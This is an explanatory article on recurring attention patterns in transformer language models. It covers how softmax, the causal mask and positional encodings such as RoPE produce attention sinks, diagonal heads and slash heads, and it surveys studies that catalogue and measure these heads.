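# Attention sinks, diagonal heads and slash heads: recurring attention patterns in transformers

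## How an attention head produces a pattern

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, by repeatedly mixing information from some positions into others. This mixing is called attention, and the components that perform it are called attention heads. For every position, a head assigns a weight to each position it can draw on, and these weights form a table called the head's attention matrix. A few shapes recur in the attention matrices of trained models: a vertical line where almost every position draws on the first token (an attention sink), a line down the diagonal where each position draws on itself (a diagonal head), and lines parallel to the diagonal where each position draws on a token a fixed distance back (slash heads). One short formula, together with the model's method of representing word order, produces all of these shapes.

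### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Many models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every input. The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given depth in the stack is called its hidden state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with hidden states of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Three years later, GPT-3 had 96 layers.

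Each layer of a modern language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their output to this vector, called the hidden state. The hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

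An attention layer contains several parallel heads. The original transformer had eight per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. Gemma 7B, a Google model that recurs in research on attention patterns, has sixteen per layer with 256 numbers each. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own smaller output matrix and adding up the results. This matters for studying single heads because each head's contribution is a separate term in the sum.

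### From queries and keys to weights

A head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the hidden state at each position into three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The query belongs to the position that is attending and the key to the position it might attend to; the value holds what the head will carry across. To score position j on behalf of position i, the head takes the dot product of query i with key j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It then divides by the square root of the vectors' length in coordinates, $d_k$. The result is the attention logit $s_{ij}$. The softmax function turns the logits into weights $A_{ij}$, and the head uses the weights to average the values:

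$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad r_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The fourth matrix maps the average $r_i$ back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position i. In the attention matrix, row i corresponds to the attending token and column j to the attended token.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the logits from getting too large. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 coordinates, a typical score without the division would be about 8 in size. Since $e^8$ is nearly 3,000, small differences between vectors would send almost all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax gradients would then be too small to learn from.

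The sums in the formula stop at i because of the causal mask. A language model learns to predict the next token and trains on all positions of a text at once, so without a mask, each position could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The mask prevents this by setting every logit with j greater than i to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every entry in the upper right triangle of the matrix is zero. Some transformers have no causal mask, including encoders, which process a complete text in both directions.

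### A five-token matrix worked by hand

Take the sequence BOS, The, cat, sat, down, and a head with simple logits. In the rows for "The", "cat" and "sat", the logit for BOS is 2.08 and every other permitted logit is 0. In the row for "down" all five logits are 0. The exponential of 2.08 is about 8 and the exponential of 0 is 1. For "sat" the mask leaves four tokens, with exponentials 8, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 11, so the weights are 8/11 = 0.73 for BOS and 1/11 = 0.09 for each of the others. The same steps fill the whole matrix:

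| attending ↓ / attended → | BOS | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.00 | | | | |
| The | 0.89 | 0.11 | | | |
| cat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| sat | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | |
| down | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The heavy cells in the first column form a vertical line that stops before the last row. In the last row, attention is diffuse, so the head outputs a plain average of all five values. In the top row, BOS can only attend to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever its logit.

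Moving the 2.08 to other cells draws the other shapes. If each token has its high logit for itself, the heavy weights (1.00, 0.89, 0.80, 0.73 and, in the last row, 0.67) run down the main diagonal. If each token has it for the token just before, the heavy weights sit one step lower: "The" on BOS, "cat" on "The", "sat" on "cat", "down" on "sat". It helps to write into each cell its lag, the number of positions between the attending and the attended token:

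| attending ↓ / attended → | BOS | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | | | | |
| The | 1 | 0 | | | |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| sat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| down | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All weights on a line parallel to the diagonal have the same lag, while a column contains the weights on one attended token at every lag. A weight where two such lines cross could belong to either pattern. For example, when "The" attends to BOS, it attends to both the first token and the previous token. We can distinguish a sink from a previous-token head only in later rows, where the first token is no longer the previous one.

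The same logit advantage also produces less weight as the row gets longer. In the example, an advantage of 2.08 gave BOS 0.89 of the weight against one other token and 0.73 against three. Against 999 other tokens, it would give BOS less than 0.01, and BOS would need an advantage of about 9.1 to get 0.90. A line therefore stays sharp across a long text only if the gap in the logits is large and consistent.

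### Why a row cannot be empty

Each weight is one exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials in its row, so the weights in a row add up to one. Exponentials are always positive. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) note in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that logits in practice are always finite, so every permitted token receives some weight above zero.

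A head cannot reduce its total attention by lowering all its logits. Subtracting the same number c from every logit in a row multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^{-c}$, which cancels. In the row for "down", each of the five weights is 0.20 whether the logits are all 0 or all −50. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no setting of them can represent "none of these tokens is relevant". A head with nothing useful to fetch must still assign weights that sum to 1, and several explanations of the attention sink start from this constraint.

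### How word order enters

The formula for the logit does not include the tokens' positions. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes self-attention as "an operation on sets". Without a mask, shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way but does not otherwise change them, so "dog" would get the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Model builders have several ways to supply position information, known as positional encodings.

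Learned absolute embeddings are the simplest way to encode position. The model learns a vector for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token there before the first layer. GPT-3 works this way. The model has no vector for positions beyond the longest sequence it trained on, so it cannot run on longer inputs.

Sinusoidal embeddings also go into the sum at the bottom of the network, but a fixed formula generates them from sines and cosines with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10{,}000\cdot 2\pi$ positions. Vaswani and colleagues chose the formula because, for any fixed n, the vector for position p + n is a linear function of the vector for position p. They hoped this would make attention by relative position easy to learn. Learned vectors gave them nearly identical results, but they thought the sinusoids might also work on sequences longer than those used in training. *Train Short,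 Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) tested this with a model trained on sequences of 512 tokens. Its predictions improved for about 20 tokens past that length, held steady up to about 50 tokens past it, and then got worse.

The relative bias in T5 (Raffel et al.) adds a learned number to each logit, depending only on the lag, and doesn't change the embeddings. Each head has 32 of these numbers, which all layers share. Each number covers a range of lags, the ranges widen as the lag grows, and all lags beyond 128 share one number. A single layer therefore cannot distinguish a lag of 200 from a lag of 2,000, but later layers can become sensitive to longer distances by combining information from earlier layers.

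ALiBi (attention with linear biases), introduced by Press and colleagues, subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the logit, a penalty that grows linearly with the lag $i-j$. The slope $m$ is fixed before training and differs from head to head. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. At a lag of 10, the steepest head subtracts 5 from the logit, which multiplies the exponential by less than 0.01, while the shallowest subtracts 0.04 and barely changes it. The same model therefore has some heads confined to the last few tokens and others that can attend to tokens much further back.

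With NoPE (no positional encoding), the logit is just the dot product of the query and key. Order enters only through the causal mask, which lets later tokens attend to more positions than earlier ones. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly gives BOS a weight of 1/i in row i, so the position can be recovered from the amount of BOS in the head's output. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a NoPE transformer can in principle recover absolute positions from the mask. They doubt that this matters much in practice, because the proof relies on a general theorem about what networks can approximate.

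### Rotary position embedding

Most of the evidence on diagonal and slash heads comes from models with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021). *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers in language, vision and 3D work. Early comparisons favoured it. EleutherAI's 2021 post *Rotary Embeddings* reports a validation loss of 2.173 for RoPE in models of over a billion parameters, against 2.223 for the T5 bias and 2.240 for learned absolute embeddings (lower is better).

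RoPE multiplies where the absolute embeddings add. It splits each query and each key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position p it turns the arrow of pair number r by the angle $p\,g_r$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1'\\x_2'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos p g_r&-\sin p g_r\\ \sin p g_r&\cos p g_r\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad g_r=10{,}000^{-2(r-1)/d_k}$$

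Write $R^p$ for the matrix that performs all these turns for position p. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the dot product of the rotated query at i with the rotated key at j is

$$(R^i q_i)^\top(R^j k_j)=q_i^\top (R^i)^\top R^j k_j$$
$$=q_i^\top R^{-i}R^{j}k_j=q_i^\top R^{-(i-j)}k_j .$$

The positions i and j affect the attention score only through their difference, i − j, which is the lag. Moving both tokens ten places along turns both arrows by the same extra angle, so the angle between them doesn't change.

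This result applies only to the rotation. The query and key are computed from hidden states, which in any layer above the first can already contain information about absolute position introduced by the causal mask. A head that uses RoPE can therefore still treat the first token differently from the rest.

The speeds $g_r$ are the RoPE frequencies. With the original base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in a little over six tokens. The slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes about 63,000 tokens to complete a circle. Later models often slow the slowest pairs further by using a larger base, such as 500,000 in Llama 3. Each pair contributes to the logit in proportion to $\cos(\varphi-g_r\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the lag and $\varphi$ is the angle from the query's arrow to the key's before rotation. If the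 two arrows start out aligned, a lag of one token reduces the fastest pair's cosine from 1 to 0.54, while a lag of a thousand tokens reduces the slowest pair's only to about 0.995. A head can therefore use the fast pairs to attend at a fixed lag.

Barbero and colleagues show that whether RoPE weakens attention with distance depends on the queries and keys. This decay is commonly described as a property of RoPE, including by Su and colleagues and in *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026). It appears if every query and key is the same constant vector, but if they are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected logit is zero at every lag. Barbero and colleagues also prove that for any nonzero query and any chosen lag, some key makes the logit largest at exactly that lag. Unlike ALiBi, which has a built-in preference for recent tokens, RoPE leaves the preferred distance to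 be learned in training.

### What an attention weight leaves open

An attention weight shows where a head reads, but what the head writes also depends on its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues show that these are separable from the matrices that set the weights, so two heads with identical attention matrices can add quite different vectors to the residual stream. A token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. In the row for "sat" above, BOS has a weight of 0.73 and "cat" has a weight of 0.09. If the value vector of BOS has length 0.1 and that of "cat" has length 5, then "cat" contributes about six times as much to the weighted average.

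By the middle layers, the hidden state at the position of "cat" also holds material from earlier tokens, so a weight on that position does not necessarily mean that the head reads the word "cat". Later layers may also not use the head's output, or may cancel it. Testing whether the model's output depends on a head therefore requires removing the head, or changing its output, and measuring the difference. Barbero and colleagues rely heavily on attention plots, but they note in a footnote that researchers still dispute whether a high weight implies a meaningful preference.

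## How researchers have catalogued attention patterns

Many of the names for these shapes come from work published in 2019 on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Its base version has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Every input begins with a special classification token, followed by one or two texts that each end with a separator token.

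### The BERT catalogues of 2019

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and averaged each head's attention. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next. Most heads gave little weight to the current token.

In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token. This token occurs twice in a typical passage, so it would have received about 1/64, or 1.6%, if attention were spread evenly. Early layers attended most to the classification token, and some heads in the deepest layers attended most to periods and commas. Clark and colleagues point out that the separator and classification tokens are present in every input and are never masked in training, while periods and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

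Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", an action with no effect, which a head takes when its usual function does not apply. For example, in one head in layer 8, the direct object of a sentence attends to its verb with 86.8% accuracy, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also found evidence against another possible explanation, that the separator gathers information about its whole passage for other heads to read. A separator with that role should attend widely, but more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other separator.

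They tested the idea by computing how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, these gradients are very small for attention to the separator. This supports the no-op reading, but gradients only describe small changes, so they don't show what would happen if all that attention went to other tokens.

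Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, classified whole attention matrices by their appearance. They labelled about 400 by hand, each from one head on one input, using five classes:

- Vertical: attention to the classification and separator tokens.
- Diagonal: attention to the previous or next token.
- Vertical with diagonal: both at once, a combination that reappears as "vertical-slash" in work on long-context inference.
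- Block: attention within one sentence of a two-sentence input, which draws squares.
- Heterogeneous: everything else.

"Diagonal" here means that tokens attend to the token immediately before or after them. In decoder terminology, most of these matrices would belong to previous-token heads, or their next-token equivalent, rather than to heads in which tokens attend to themselves.

Vertical matrices made up 30% of the hand-labelled sample. Kovaleva and colleagues then trained an image classifier on the sample, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1, and applied it to BERT's attention on seven language tasks. The share of matrices classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on one paraphrase task to 61% on another. They treat these figures as an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture linguistic structure, since the class includes any matrix that doesn't fit the others. They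 had also expected some vertical lines to mark nouns, verbs or negations. A few heads did give these words extra weight, but the amounts were negligible compared with the weight on special tokens.

Later work found that these shares depend on which quantity the matrix shows. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the count after removing the part of each attention matrix that cancels out when the head multiplies it by the values. The vertical classes shrank, the block and diagonal classes grew, and the heterogeneous class hardly changed. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced how much each original input token contributes to a head's result. By that measure, vertical and diagonal lines faded, while blocks remained visible up to layer 4. The two results on diagonals are compatible because the hidden state at a neighbouring position already mixes information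 from many tokens.

### Positional heads and pruning

Clark and Kovaleva described common attention patterns, but this does not establish which ones a model relies on to perform well. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, using translation models whose encoders have 48 heads. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell at the same relative position at least 90% of the time. This definition allows any relative position, but the positional heads they found all attended to the token immediately before or after. Other heads followed grammatical relations, and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

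Voita and colleagues tested which heads mattered by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate and continuing training with a penalty on open gates. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. On a standard English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a score that compares a translation with a human reference, by 0.15. On film subtitles, a model with four encoder heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. A model pruned to 17 encoder heads still had positional, syntactic and rare-word heads.

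With fewer heads left, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. Removing heads from a model can therefore change the labels of those that remain.

Voita and colleagues measured how strongly a head concentrates on one token by averaging its maximum attention weight, leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol because it is "not a real token". Their positional heads average above 0.8. A head that sends most of its attention to the end-of-sentence symbol looks unfocused on this measure. Their three functions include no class for such heads, so their list omits the pattern that dominated Clark's results.

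### Automated discovery

Hand labelling does not scale to models with thousands of heads. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention matrices as images. They ran StarCoder2, a family of code models with 720 to 1,920 heads each, on 256-token inputs of Java code and collected 72 million matrices. They then trained a masked autoencoder on them, a network that learns a compact summary of each matrix by filling in a hidden half.

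Training on the raw attention weights failed because a few very large ones dominated the error, so Katzy and colleagues took logarithms first. On a log scale, the step from 0.009 to 0.09 looks as large as the step from 0.09 to 0.9. This makes faint lines visible, but a line's brightness is no longer proportional to its share of the head's attention.

They then ran each model on 11 tasks with 10,000 inputs per task and grouped the summaries separately for each head. The groups included diagonal bands, vertical lines, mixtures of the two, and nested squares that Katzy and colleagues had not seen described before. Most heads in the smallest model had only a few groups, while many in the 7-billion-parameter model had more, especially in later layers. A classifier using these groups predicted with 55% to 70% accuracy whether the model's completion was correct, where guessing would give 50%.

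In one of the 11 tasks, the models received random tokens. The squares disappeared, but one diagonal pattern remained that closely resembled a pattern from real code. Katzy and colleagues compare the real-code pattern to an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A purely positional explanation is more likely for the pattern on random tokens, because 256 tokens drawn evenly from a large vocabulary contain hardly any of the repeats an induction head depends on. However, the evidence is a single matrix judged by eye.

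Another weakness of the autoencoder, which Katzy and colleagues acknowledge, is that it summarises the complete image, so the same motif at two sizes can end up in different groups. Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, start from handcrafted features instead. They compute these features for attention matrices from several models and many prompts, compress them with principal component analysis, and represent each head as a cloud of points, one for each matrix. The distance between two clouds measures how similarly the two heads behave, so a user can look for heads similar to a known one without first assigning every head to a class.

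Automatic grouping still involves choices. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clusters the attention heads of a protein model. One standard criterion supported three clusters and another supported two. The researchers chose three because this separated heads that attend at fixed relative positions from heads that attend to particular amino acids. The diagonal and vertical shapes therefore appear outside human language too, but the researchers treated them as separate classes partly to make the results easier to interpret.

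### A census of one decoder model

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where attention weight goes rather than sorting pictures of attention patterns. The study covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a decoder model with RoPE, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For 102,400 attending tokens, Oskin assigned each head's weight to one of twelve operations according to the attended token's distance and type.

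About 60% of all attention went to sinks. The share was 84% in layer 2 and between 35% and 39% in layers 0 and 13. Oskin counts as sinks the BOS token, the first 64 positions, every newline, and any token that takes more than 5% of the passage's attention, so the 60% is not comparable with figures for the first token alone. This broad definition also excludes any strong vertical line from the other categories, whatever caused it.

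The remaining 40% divides as follows:

| Attended token | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The attending token itself | 7.2% |
| Previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of a token and their neighbours | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks | 5.8% |

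The previous token receives only about 3% of total attention when sinks are included, but attending to it is the largest single operation in 214 heads. A token's attention to itself is the largest in another 69. In the median head, the largest operation holds only 23% of the non-sink weight. By this measure, Oskin rates one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

That result depends on how the operations are categorised. When Oskin counted distant function words as a separate operation, the number of mixed heads rose from 18 to 91. Grouping the operations into four broad families made 191 heads nearly pure, all of them local readers. Oskin concludes that earlier studies found specialised heads partly because they used broader categories.

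In the census, Oskin also tested a larger change than Clark's gradients measure, taking all the weight a head gives to sinks and spreading it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers reported, this did more damage than switching the head off. Small changes to sink attention may be harmless, as in BERT, but moving all of it onto ordinary tokens adds noise.

### Thresholds, averages and units

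The number of heads of each kind that a study finds depends on its cut-off. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses six classes: induction, previous token, duplicate token, first token, self, and an average over the tokens two to five back. For each class, it divides the head's attention to the target by the share the target would get if attention were spread evenly. It then assigns the head to the class with the highest ratio, if that ratio is above 30. A single target therefore needs about 24% of the head's attention to qualify in a 128-token input, but only 1.5% in a 2,048-token input.

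Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, instead classify heads by fixed shares of attention. A head counts as a sink if BOS receives at least 40% of its attention. It counts as a dual-pattern head if two patterns together receive at least 60% of its attention and the weaker pattern receives at least a tenth of that combined share.

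Consider a head that, in a 1,000-token text, gives BOS 60% of its attention and the previous token 8%, and spreads the rest thinly. The rules classify it differently:

| Rule | Result for this head |
|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: over half of attention on a neighbour | Not a previous-token head |
| Voita and colleagues: largest weight at one lag, with special tokens left out | Positional head |
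| *Spectral Probe-Circuits*: highest ratio to an even spread | First-token head |
| Súkeník and colleagues: shares of total attention | Sink and previous-token head |
| Oskin: shares after removing sinks | Diffuse, with 20% on the previous token |

Averaging over tokens can also hide differences between them. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, score a sink by the mean weight that all tokens in a sequence give to BOS. In the earlier five-token matrix, that mean is 0.72, although the last token spreads its attention evenly and shows no sink. A mean of 0.5 could come from a head in which every token gives BOS half its attention, or from one in which half the tokens give it all their attention and the rest give it none. Súkeník and colleagues therefore define sinks and diagonals for individual tokens, so that a head can show a sink for some tokens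 and a different pattern for others.

Averaging whole attention matrices over several prompts favours positional patterns. A head that always attends three tokens back produces the same line in every prompt, but an induction head's line moves with the repeated words, so it blurs in the average even if it is sharp in each prompt. Because some patterns depend on the text, Java files, novels and exam questions may each give a different catalogue of the same model. In a 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread post presenting HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads, Anthropic researchers warn that a head can behave quite differently on broad data and on a specific dataset.

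The single head may also be the wrong unit to catalogue. A 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread lists an open question about how far functions are spread across several heads in a layer. If they often are, a head that looks diffuse on its own could be working with other heads to perform a specific function.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, classify heads by how their attention moves from one row of the attention map to the next. In a re-access pattern, attention stays on the same tokens, forming a vertical line on the map. In a sequential pattern, it moves forward one token at a time, forming a line parallel to the diagonal. A seasonal pattern repeats periodically, and an unpredictable one jumps around the text, as in heads that retrieve relevant facts from far back. This scheme groups diagonal heads, previous-token heads and heads with any longer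 fixed lag together as sequential.

Most of the other catalogues could not have identified a head with a long fixed lag. Clark and colleagues counted only the current, previous and next tokens, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* has no positional class beyond five tokens back. Oskin's census would divide the weight of a head that always attended exactly 300 tokens back between distant content words and distant function words, the same categories it would use for heads that choose distant targets by meaning. Finding such a head requires measuring the average weight at each lag separately, as the definition of slash heads does.

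## How the first token becomes an attention sink

A vertical line in an attention map is easier to find than a long fixed lag because it appears in the same column in every text. In decoder models, the most common vertical line is the attention sink at the first token. The term "attention sink" comes from 2023 research on running models on texts longer than their memory can hold.

### The StreamingLLM experiment

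A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so that it does not have to compute them again for each new token. The cache grows with the text. An obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models break down once the first tokens leave the cache. They ran Llama-2-13B, a model from Meta, on a book of 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between:

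| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The first four tokens hold almost none of the book's content, and replacing them with line breaks works nearly as well. The model therefore depends on having tokens at the start of the text, but their content hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. In plots of Llama-2-7B's average attention logits, the first two layers attended more to recent tokens, while heads in all later layers attended heavily to the first token.

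The breakdown happens because softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1. In the row for "sat" in the five-token matrix, BOS has a weight of 0.73. If BOS leaves the cache, the weight of each of the other three tokens rises from 0.09 to 0.33, and their combined contribution to the head's output more than triples. In a head that gives BOS a weight of 0.95, that contribution would grow twentyfold. When this happens in most heads at once, later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

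StreamingLLM, the method Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache. If tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 remain, the model treats them as positions 0 to 6, so the lag to the first token never exceeds the size of the cache. With this method, models from four families ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens, but they could not use anything from the discarded middle of the text.

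Xiao and colleagues concluded that models typically use several initial tokens as sinks, though their results support this mainly for Llama-2. Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 3,360 with no initial tokens kept to 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. For Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B, keeping one token worked as well as keeping four. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 needs more because its developers added BOS tokens before cutting the training text into chunks, which left a mostly random token at the start of each chunk. They also trained a small model with the same learned token at the start of every training sample. That model reached its best perplexity, 18.01, with only this token kept, while an ordinary model of the same size had 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two.

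### Measuring a sink

Xiao and colleagues identified sinks from plots. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed a measure that several later studies have adopted. For each head, they average the weight on token k over all the positions that can attend to it. They then count the share of the model's heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

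$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}A_{ik},\qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k=\frac{\text{number of heads with }\alpha_k>\epsilon}{\text{number of heads}}$$

Here T is the length of the text. In the five-token matrix, BOS averages 0.72 and "The" has an $\alpha$ of 0.13, so with Gu's threshold of 0.3 the head has a sink at BOS only. A head that spread its weight evenly over 64 tokens would score about 0.07 for the first token. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and gives results that don't depend too heavily on the length of the text. The sink rate still tends to fall as texts get longer, so they keep the length fixed, for example at 64 tokens. A sink rate of 90% means that 90% of heads pass the threshold, and the first token's share of all attention may be lower.

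By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink at the first token, as do 77% of those in GPT2-XL, a large version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Even Pythia-14M, with only 14 million parameters, has sinks. Fine-tuning for chat has little effect on the rate in most of the models Gu and colleagues tested.

A sink is a token that receives a large share of attention without its content calling for it, and the measure tests only whether the share is large. To address this, Gu and colleagues replaced the text with random tokens, which leaves nothing meaningful to attend to. The rate was still 91% in LLaMA3-8B and 70% in GPT2-XL.

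*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes another rule. A token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than τ times the average over all tokens, with 1,000 as an example value for τ. Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the average is 1 and a token can receive at most 1 from each row. With τ at 1,000, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify, even if every head attended only to that token.

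### How a model builds a sink

The process starts with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. Each head therefore returns that token's value vector at the first position, and the hidden state there depends only on the token and, in models that have one, its position embedding. Every later position receives a mixture of several tokens.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a simple model of the difference this makes. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and that two different ones have an average dot product of c. Then the expected squared length of a head's weighted average at position i is

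$$c+(1-c)\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^2 .$$

At the first position the sum is 1, so the length is also 1. If c is 0.3 and a later token spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, the sum is 1/64 and the length falls to about 0.56, because the differing parts of the vectors partly cancel out. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th.

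Length alone probably does not identify the first token, because the lengths at the first two positions in Llama-3.2-1B are nearly equal (1.04 and 1.03). Peng and colleagues suggest that direction also matters, since an unmixed output keeps a more consistent direction across texts. They cite more direct evidence from *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink when it was blocked from attending to anything before it. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output also turned it into a sink, but simply making its hidden state longer did not.

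The feed-forward networks in the early layers then amplify the signal by writing very large values into a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations and found some that were 100,000 times larger than other activations. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and barely change with the input. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they also stay roughly constant in the residual stream through most of the intermediate layers.

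Most current models normalise the hidden state before each attention layer by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. An example with four coordinates shows what this does to a massive activation:

| Hidden state | After normalisation |
|---|---|
| First token of one text: (1000, 1, −1, 2) | (2.000, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004) |
| First token of another text: (1000, −3, 2, 1) | (2.000, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002) |
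| Ordinary token: (1, 1, −1, 2) | (0.76, 0.76, −0.76, 1.51) |

When the hidden state is normalised, the large value sets the scale, so the differences between the two first tokens shrink almost to nothing. A head computes its key from this normalised state, so the first token's key is nearly the same in every text. In Llama-3.1-8B with no BOS token, Peng and colleagues found that after two layers the hidden states at the first position pointed in almost the same direction whatever the text. A large hidden state also keeps its direction during training, because a sideways change of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

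Once the key is fixed, a head can learn queries that point towards it. Gu and colleagues show that the high logits come from this alignment rather than from the key's length. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's hidden state is huge, but its key is much shorter than other keys. For example, if a query has length 10, the first key has length 3 and the cosine between them is 0.9, their dot product is 27. An ordinary key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 gives only 10. In models with RoPE, the alignment must also hold at every lag despite the rotation, so it must come mostly from the slowly rotating pairs of coordinates.

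The first token's value vector is also much shorter than the others, so a head that attends mostly to this token adds little to the residual stream. One likely reason is that the normalisation step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Peng and colleagues found that these factors shrink the outlying coordinates to an ordinary size, while the first token's remaining coordinates stay close to zero. The key and value matrices therefore receive a small input vector.

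Attention sinks may also have triggers other than massive activations. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the layer at which at least half of the heads put more than 0.3 of their attention on the first token. In Alibaba's Qwen3, this happened at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. Under their strict criterion, the jump to massive activations came at layer 6 in both groups, so the sink formed before the jump for the 10 early prompts.

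Yang and Song found a broader change in the hidden states about two to three layers before a sink forms. The change appears in the singular values of the hidden states, which measure how much the tokens of a prompt vary along different directions. Editing only these values after a layer had computed its attention changed the sinks in later layers. The edits weakened sinks in two models and strengthened them in a third, but the effects were small. In Qwen2.5, opposite edits of equal size changed the next layer's attention to the first token by about 0.02.

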